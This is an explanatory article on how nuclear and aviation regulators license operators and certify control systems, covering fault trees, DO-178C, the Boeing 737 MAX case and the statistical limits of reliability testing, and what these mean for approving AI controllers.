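# What nuclear power and aerospace can teach about certifying AI control systems

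## Licensed operators, certified equipment and the meaning of a control role

Nuclear power stations and airliners are safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can kill people or seriously damage property and the environment. Governments regulate them through two approvals. A regulator examines and licenses the people who run the reactor or fly the aircraft, and it reviews the design of the equipment before anyone may use it. Both industries also use reports of faults and near misses to revise training and designs. Regulators did not design either approval for AI systems, which companies and laboratories have now begun to bring into the same control rooms, mostly to give advice and in at least one case to move a control rod.

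### Inside a reactor control room

When the grid needs less power, an operator at a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, inserts control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. The operator watches the power fall on meters and displays in the control room. Ordinary automatic controllers keep other quantities steady, for example by adjusting the feedwater valves to hold the water in the steam generators near its set level. A separate protection system compares readings such as reactor power and coolant pressure with fixed limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the system drops the rods into the core and shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval.

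Much of the operator's job is watching, and judging whether the instruments are right. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) describe this in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and readily tell when a circuit is misbehaving. If they doubt a gauge, they compare it with another channel or a different instrument.

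An airliner divides the work in a similar way. The pilots choose an altitude and the autopilot holds it. On many modern airliners, the flight-control computers also limit commands that would stall the wing.

The operator, the level controller and the protection system all have a control role, meaning authority to change the state of a plant or vehicle, but their approvals are quite different.

### The two approvals

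An operator licence permits a named person to operate a given kind of plant or aircraft, and the regulator grants it after training and an examination. For American reactors, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, nobody may act as a reactor operator without an NRC licence. The eCFR defines a reactor's "controls" as the mechanisms that directly affect its power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). Each licence covers only one facility and the controls named in the licence, and the holder cannot transfer it, according to *Conditions of licenses*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the federal rule. The plant's owner may not let anyone without a licence manipulate the controls. This prohibition appears in both the older rules and the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*,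 which belong to a set of reactor rules new in 2026.

Certification is a regulator's finding that a design meets the safety rules for a stated use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so for the EU. The FAA also licenses American pilots, but it calls the licence a "pilot certificate", which is easy to confuse with the certification of a design. In the EU, national authorities issue pilots' licences under common European rules. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the company that runs a nuclear site, and the company must assess and appoint its own control-room staff under arrangements that ONR inspects.

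No regulator in this list certifies a piece of software for use everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. They explain that the harm a program can do depends on its surroundings. A program that holds altitude well on one aircraft may be dangerous on another that responds more sharply to the same command. Developers still have to write good code, but that is only a small part of establishing that a program is safe in a particular aircraft.

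Reactor equipment goes through the same kind of review. Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1, dates from 1962 and runs at one kilowatt, about the heat output of a toaster. In February 2017, the university applied to amend the reactor's licence so it could replace the instruments and controls with digital ones. The NRC approved the amendment on 1 April 2019, according to Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*. The approval applies only to that reactor, so another university with identical equipment could not rely on it alone.

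### Hazards, failures and layers of defence

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. It differs from a failure, in which a part no longer does what it should. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a small vane on the fuselage indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from the vane was a failure. The hazard was the aircraft pitching down near the ground without a command from its pilots, which led to two fatal crashes.

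The distinction matters because a hazard can arise while most of the equipment works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the MCAS crashes as requirements failures because nobody had properly considered how likely a single-sensor fault was or what it would lead to. They report no accident to a modern aircraft caused by software departing from its specification, and in their account the errors have always been made earlier, when engineers decided what the system should do.

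Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares rare, catastrophic reactor meltdowns with frequent, less severe car crashes to show that one measure of risk has to cover both. No system has zero risk, so society has to decide how much it will tolerate, and regulators turn part of that judgement into numerical targets.

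A safety function is something the plant must achieve to stay safe, such as stopping the chain reaction, whatever equipment achieves it. Engineers protect these functions with redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the job needs. For example, a plant with three pressure sensors can shut the reactor down when any two detect high pressure, so one broken sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause a needless one. Defence in depth adds different layers of protection, each backing up the one before it. If the control system lets the pressure climb, the protection system shuts the reactor down. If the shutdown comes too late, the containment building holds the radioactive material in.

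All of this depends on the safeguards failing separately. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards, as when the 2011 tsunami flooded emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi. Software is especially vulnerable because identical copies of a program contain identical errors. Three copies of MCAS given the same false reading would all have pushed the nose down. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise the same concern about installing one AI system at several reactor sites. Engineers can have a second version built independently. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this helps, but they find it very hard to say by how much.

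### Grades of control role

A system at the lowest grade only advises. In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant for American nuclear plants, after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part of NIVA uses regulatory guides and industry standards to answer plain-language questions. The other searches operating experience, the industry's record of events, faults and near misses, by meaning as well as by keyword. Staff read what NIVA finds and decide what to do. Such tools have spread fast. The operators of nearly all of the 94 US reactors had an offer to bring AI into their operations this year, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

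ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, sounds an alert and also recommends a turn, climb or descent. The pilot has to follow or ignore that recommendation almost at once, whereas an engineer can spend an afternoon checking a document from NIVA. In practice, having so little time to decide moves some of the pilot's authority to the machine.

At the next grade up, a system acts while a person supervises. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode continuously moves the aircraft's control surfaces, while the pilots watch it and can disconnect it.

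A system may also act by itself inside limits that other equipment enforces. In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team in Idaho had adjusted PUR-1's power from several states away, with part of the computing in a Virginia data centre. The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a reward. The system determined how to move an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout. This is an early demonstration of one modest task on a very small reactor, and the release gives no figures for how well the model performed.

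Similarly, American law already treats a machine and a licensed person as alternatives for one task at commercial reactors. On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional new set of rules for reactor licensing. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53, unlike the older rules, permits load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The plant must have something that can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Under the eCFR text, this can be a protection system with extra-cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator.

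At the top grade, a system acts alone. The reactor protection system in the control-room scene has this authority, but only over one decision. Part 53 extends this idea to a class of plant whose safety analysis contains no credited human action, meaning an action an operator must take for the results to be acceptable. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must rely on safety features that no credible human error can disable, some of which may work through the plant's inherent physical characteristics.

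The NRC has loosened the operator licence at plants that can stay safe on their own, but still wrote it for people. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at these plants. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the general licence goes to "any individual" whose job may involve the controls.

The equipment with the most authority in today's plants is some of the simplest. A protection system is allowed to act without an operator's approval because engineers can state in advance exactly when it will act.

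An AI system's level of control does not by itself determine how dangerous its mistakes would be. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC rate AI uses on two scales, one for autonomy and one for the consequences of failure. They give an example in which an AI system causes harm through advice alone, with no control over the plant. It analyzes turbine maintenance data and identifies work that the plant could cut. After the plant cuts that work, the turbine trips more often, which trips the reactor and activates the protection system more often than planned.

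### Conventional software, learned components and general-purpose models

Engineers write conventional control software by refining requirements into a precise specification, then turning the specification into program logic that another engineer can read line by line. Goodloe defines correctness for such a program in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the required result. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. For the steam generator controller, φ might be that the water level lies between two marks, which a tester can check.

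A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, and a procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples. As Goodloe, who works at NASA, puts it, "the data is the algorithm". It is difficult to specify what such a component should do. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. An engineer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs and still have no specification against which to test a program that recognises birds.

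Some learned components do have a specification, φ. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, for example, so they can write down what a learned version must do and test it against that. Training can also stop before installation, so a learned component need not keep changing in service. Either way, it lacks readable logic of the kind that reactor operators memorise. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

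Learned components may also respond to situations that nobody programmed for. The three regulators reserve the word "autonomy" for this and use "automation" for systems that follow fixed rules, such as reactor protection systems. Autonomy is the main reason to use AI in a control role and a large part of why such AI is difficult to approve.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is a learned system built for many uses, and its developer does not know whether a customer will ask it for a poem or a valve setting. The PUR-1 model, by contrast, was built for one task at one reactor. FERMI, the family of models that finds records for NIVA, was trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents and serves only the nuclear industry.

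Bloomfield and Rushby show how this affects the usual safety process. Engineers first describe the environment and what the system should do in it, then look for hazards and set safety requirements to address them. After that, they specify the mechanism and check it. Any learned component is hard to specify and check because nobody knows in detail how it works. A general-purpose model makes the earlier steps hard too, because it has no environment until someone installs it in a plant. Whoever installs it has to carry out those steps with a model that someone else trained.

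### Equipment or operator?

Goodloe observes that safety-critical industries usually draw a clear line between hardware and software, which are certified, and human operators, who are licensed. An AI controller is hard to classify because it is software, which would normally be certified as part of a plant or an aircraft, but its developers may want it to take over work that people do now. That work includes judging unfamiliar situations, which is a large part of what the operator licence is for. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a US Energy Department scientist gave a presentation to the International Atomic Energy Agency describing a future in which AI could replace people in nuclear plants.

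A regulator could approve an AI controller as equipment, as an operator, or as both. Equipment approval requires a statement of what the controller must do in the conditions it will meet, and nobody can yet write one for the most open-ended tasks. Several people have proposed licensing the learned parts instead, arguing that the skills in a licensing examination are already well documented. Goodloe finds the idea reasonable but incomplete, because human licensing also relies on minimum ages and long apprenticeships, and researchers do not understand well what these contribute. Requiring both approvals would help only if licensing could catch faults that equipment approval had missed.

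## How conventional control systems are certified

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the regulator that dangerous equipment failures will be very rare and that no single failure will cause a crash. Much of this work happens before there is anything to test. Engineers decide what each function is for and how serious its failure could be, which determines how much backup equipment it needs and how thoroughly they must check it.

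The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one accepted way of doing this, and industry standards supply the detail. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains how the standards fit together. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A the safety assessment, and DO-178C the software.

### Rating how badly a function can fail

On many modern airliners, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft's nose up or down. Early in the design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they go through everything this control function does and ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. Each answer is a "failure condition", which they rate by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, regardless of which part caused it.

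| Severity class | Worst effect | Highest average frequency, per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
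| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

If the elevators respond a little slowly, the condition is probably minor. If the computers fail and leave the pilots with a crude backup that takes all their attention, it may be hazardous. If the elevators swing fully nose-down on their own and the pilots cannot stop them, it is catastrophic. The development assurance level in the last column is how rigorously engineers must build the function.

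The same fault can fall into different classes depending on where it happens. Luettig and colleagues assessed an experimental system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's computers. They found that failing to detect any lights in the cabin would have no safety effect, because the emergency lighting would still work, but they rated the same failure in the emergency lighting as hazardous.

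### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ or one in a billion flight hours, goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British officials in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's system failures together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every catastrophic failure condition proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred and gave each an equal share:

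10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions was an assumption. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 450 million hours. Over that time, one catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 45 accidents. Airliners have far fewer accidents than that, so most of their catastrophic failure conditions must be much less likely than the limit allows. The FAA states that the figures are not accident-rate goals. A design that meets the numerical limit can still fail to comply with the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

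Another rule requires engineers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and to show that the result will not be catastrophic. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, such as for a failure that any experienced person would agree will not occur, but it does not let manufacturers use a probability calculation to argue for that exception.

### A small fault tree

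One computer cannot control an aircraft's elevators alone, because a single fault could then drive them fully nose-down. Engineers therefore add a second computer, called a monitor, that checks the first one's commands and disconnects it if they make no sense, so it would take two faults to move the elevators that way.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Here there is only one combination:

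- The command computer wrongly orders full nose-down about once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The monitor has already failed and nobody has noticed. It fails about once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours, so the chance that it is dead when needed is at most 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 10⁻⁴.

Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. If the mechanics tested the monitor every 1,000 hours instead, the result would be ten times the limit.

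A hidden failure like the dead monitor is called a latent failure. Until September 2024, American rules did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which one latent failure plus one further failure could cause a catastrophe, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). EASA had adopted criteria similar to the new American rule more than four years earlier. Engineers must now eliminate such combinations where practical. Where they cannot, the chance that the latent failure is present must be no more than one in a thousand, and the rate of the other failure no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Both limits apply even if the combined probability of the two failures is already low enough. In one of the FAA's worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion per flight, but the design does not comply because the latent failure has a four-in-a-thousand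 chance of being present.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two computers fail independently. Suppose they sit in the same equipment bay, and one in a hundred dangerous faults in the command computer comes from overheating that also disables the monitor. The two then fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit, and testing the monitor more often does not reduce that rate.

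In practice, this design would fail certification before anyone did the calculations. If engineers cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. Engineers therefore spend much of the assessment looking for shared causes. They check which parts are installed close together, what a bird strike or a burst tyre could damage at once, and whether one design or maintenance error could affect several parts. The FAA's list of things to look for includes sensors that feed more than one system.

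The safety analysis can also rely on pilots to respond to a failure, which is known as crediting a human action. The manufacturer has to check that the aircraft will alert the pilots, that they will recognise the problem and that they can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the failure is recognisable and the response does not involve excessive work, the analysis can treat the pilots' response as certain to succeed. A computer given the same job would need a failure rate and probably a backup.

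### What DO-178C requires of software

The failure rates in the fault tree were for hardware. Manufacturers can count how often a type of chip burns out, but a program does not wear out, and any mistake in it recurs whenever the same circumstances arise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. Testing every possible input to a complex program is also impossible. Regulators therefore look at how developers wrote and checked the software.

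*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the history of the software guidance published by RTCA, an American standards body. RTCA published the first version in 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 expanded the number of software levels, and a committee finished the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. Level A software, whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26 objectives and level E has none.

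For the elevator software, developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and refine them until they are detailed enough to code from. They keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. They must remove or explain any code that serves no requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so the tests check whether the program does what it should.

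The testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). As Hayhurst and colleagues explain, this means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

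Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, or if the pilot presses a test button. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Aircraft low? | Wheels up? | Button pressed? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The warning changes within each pair, so each condition matters. If a programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", the warning would have sounded in test 2 and exposed the mistake. Trying every combination would take eight tests. According to LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. With 20 conditions, the minimum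 is 21 tests instead of about a million.

MC/DC cannot find a missing requirement. If the engineers had forgotten that the warning should also sound when the flaps are in the wrong position, all four tests would still pass.

DO-178C also requires independent checking, especially at levels A and B. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

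Developers who meet all 71 DO-178C objectives have shown that people looked for mistakes in a disciplined way and corrected the ones they found. They have not shown that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has measured that rate, and no practical amount of testing could. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out DO-178C's unstated argument that software following it is safe enough to fly. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. They also found the reasons linking the evidence to the conclusions hard to discern, and the industry has much better evidence that the method works than explanations of why it does.

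### How reactor designers do it

Nuclear designers start by choosing a set of severe but credible events, called design-basis events, and then show that the plant can withstand each one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these events as justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, that bound an endless range of possibilities.

A standard case in the United States is a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The designer calculates how the water drains away and how the emergency pumps replace it. Among other things, the calculation has to show that the metal cladding around the fuel stays below 2,200°F (1,204°C).

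Under the single-failure criterion, a nuclear plant must cope with an accident even if its most important piece of safety equipment, such as an emergency generator, also fails. Aviation has a similar rule, but reactor designers must assume that the failure occurs after an accident has already begun.

Analysts also estimate core damage frequency, which is how often they expect all accident sequences combined to damage the reactor core. They combine fault trees, like the one for the elevators, with event trees, which follow an accident forward through each safeguard that might work or fail. The NRC's usual benchmark is about one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

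The nuclear benchmark is numerically ten times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, but the two aren't directly comparable because it covers a whole plant, while the aviation limit covers one failure condition out of many. Nuclear analysts also estimate the probability of operator errors, which the FAA considers infeasible for pilots. These estimates are uncertain, but including them means the result accounts for human error.

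Designers keep a reactor's protection system separate from its ordinary controls, so that a fault in the controls cannot also block a shutdown. They give each redundant channel its own location, cables and power supply. They also use diversity, which means detecting the same problem through different measurements or responding to it with different kinds of equipment. In February 1983, two identical circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey both failed to open when the protection system ordered a shutdown. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants of this type to install diverse equipment that would start backup cooling if the normal shutdown failed.

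The NRC expects applicants to plan for shared software faults as well as develop software carefully to prevent them. Since 1993, its policy has been that applicants should assess what would happen if such a fault disabled a digital protection system during each design-basis event, and show that the plant could handle the event by other means. In 2023, it began to accept some risk-based arguments as an alternative.

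None of this helps if the event a system is designed to withstand is too small. At Fukushima Daiichi, the company estimated that the largest tsunami would reach about 6 metres. The water in 2011 reached about 14 metres and flooded emergency generators that were not defective.

### The eight steps, and where they go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby break the traditional process into eight steps. For the elevators, the steps would be:

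1. **Environment.** Describe the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how they fail.
2. **System requirements.** State what the function must do, such as pitch the nose as the pilot commands.
3. **Hazard analysis.** Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as a pitch-down that nobody commanded.
4. **Safety requirements.** Set limits on how often this may happen and rule out any single failure that could cause it.
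5. **Requirements validation.** Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards create. The monitor, for example, might disconnect a healthy computer.
6. **System specification.** Describe how the two computers will work.
7. **Implementation and verification.** Build the system and show that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. **Safety case.** Assemble a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an assurance case.

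Engineers repeat the steps because design work often reveals new hazards. DO-178C mostly concerns steps 6 and 7. Bloomfield and Rushby blame modern aircraft accidents on early mistakes, all of them in step 5, often combined with mistakes in steps 1 to 4 or wider failings in the organisations involved. They blame none on step 7, although its methods are quite elementary. People review the code, inspect it with software tools and test it, but use very little mathematical proof.

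An accident over the Indian Ocean in 2008 fits their account. Australian investigators found that a faulty unit on an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, was sending brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control computers had logic to ignore such spikes, but it failed if two came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The designers had not considered this pattern when they specified the logic.

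In 2001, a motion sensor failed on a Boeing 777, and the navigation unit stopped using it. When another sensor failed near Perth in 2005, a software error brought the first one back into use, and the aircraft pitched up and slowed until the stall warning sounded. Certification testing had not caught the error, which shows that serious software errors can get through verification. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not contradict a claim about accidents.

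The claim also depends partly on how one classifies failures. Once a program matches its specification, almost any accident it causes will count as a requirements failure. Still, the practical advice is sound, because more testing against the same specification would not have protected the passengers on Flight 72. Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which they call typical but egregious.

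### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane repeatedly activated MCAS, the automatic nose-down function. Official investigations in Indonesia, Ethiopia and the United States reconstructed how this design was approved.

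The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines produced extra lift, which made the control column feel too light to meet the certification rules. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail to which the elevators are attached. The original version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

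Flight tests then showed a similar problem at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. A single false angle reading could now activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the electric trim switches, MCAS could move it again five seconds later, and could do so repeatedly.

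Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and rated this as "major" in normal flight, two classes below "catastrophic", because it expected the pilots to notice and correct the stabiliser's movement within a few seconds. If they could not hold the nose up, they were to follow an existing procedure and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct each of them.

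The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser, without reproducing the other effects of a false angle reading. On the accident flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the pilots had unreliable airspeed and altitude readings.

Boeing had evidence that a slow pilot response to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, could be disastrous. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation of the original, weaker version of MCAS, and found the result catastrophic.

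Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. The rules allowed this because Boeing had rated the failure condition as major, based on an assumption about the pilots. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design, however reliable the vane was.

The earlier arithmetic shows how important that assumption was. A major failure condition is allowed to happen up to about once per 100,000 flight hours. In the example fleet, which flies 450 million hours, that would allow about 4,500 false activations. If one crew in a hundred lost control, there would be about 45 crashes.

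The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The crew on the flight before the accident met the same fault, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit. They eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and reached their destination. The next day, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed over control, and the aircraft dived soon afterwards.

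The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements said they did not. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work, which made it less independent than the formal process suggests.

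**The risk estimate between the crashes.** On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. In early December, its staff estimated the risk of keeping the aircraft in service. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly, and still projected about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. By the FAA's definition, a catastrophic failure should not be expected even once in the life of a fleet.

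The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software because it judged the risk acceptable for that period. The second crash came about three months later. The risk estimate depended heavily on the 99 per cent figure, a kind of number that the FAA's certification guidance treats as infeasible to calculate. If the estimate had assumed that one crew in ten would fail to respond correctly, the same method would have projected roughly ten times as many accidents.

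The case mostly supports Bloomfield and Rushby. MCAS moved the stabiliser as its designers had specified, so better code reviews would not have helped. But Boeing had identified the hazard in step 3. It misjudged the severity, then made MCAS much stronger without adequately repeating the assessment. A lack of independence also contributed, since some of the people best placed to question the rating did not know what they were rating.

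In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both vanes and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Its 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA now advises manufacturers to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, but still lets them treat a reasonable response as certain to succeed.

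## What testing and operating hours can prove

DO-178C does not require developers to measure how often their software fails. Counting failures works well for checking modest reliability targets, but it would take impractically long to show that software meets the targets set for airliners.

### How long a run without failure must last

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), which shrinks as the run gets longer. An assessor who wants to rule out a rate of r or worse can choose a run so long that a controller that bad would get through it only one time in twenty:

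e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/r

If the controller runs for 3/r hours without failing, the assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below r per hour. For 99 per cent confidence, it must run for 4.6/r hours without failing. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate both figures in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The same rule works for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor protection system, with demands counted instead of hours.

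| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Run without failure | Time this would take |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | Three weeks at one test a minute |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years for one copy running nonstop |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | One year for 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 100 years for the same 10,000 aircraft |

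The last row shows aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. One failure during the run would raise the requirement to about 4.7/r. That figure holds only if nobody changes the software in response to the failure.

Running 30,000 test demands is practical, but the demands have to be representative. Testers must draw them from the accidents the plant could have, in roughly the proportions in which they would occur. Feeding the same pipe break into a program 30,000 times counts as only one test. The system must also behave in the test as it would in service, which is not guaranteed with some AI models.

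### Butler and Finelli's argument

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method removes the need for these long runs.

They argued that software can have a failure rate even though it is either right or wrong for a given input, because nobody can predict when a bad input will arrive and so the failures look random from outside. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt). The 3/r rule comes from the same curve.

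They then took a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy running nonstop would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

One experiment suggests that developers would take far too long to reach the target by fixing the faults they find in testing. A program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after one bug was removed to 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

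Several versions of a program, written by separate teams, could also vote on each output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, joint failures might happen once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failures in either case, so it could not show which rate was right.

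Butler and Finelli concluded that designers must either accept a less demanding target or give up trying to show by experiment that a system meets it. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't cover a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. A reactor protection system comes closer to qualifying, although each realistic test takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

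### An even chance of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run perfectly for t₀ hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a "prior" belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer initially has no reason to favour any failure rate over another, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

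t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

This is consistent with the 3/r rule. After 3 billion hours without a failure, the same observer is 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, but still sees an even chance of a failure in the next 3 billion hours.

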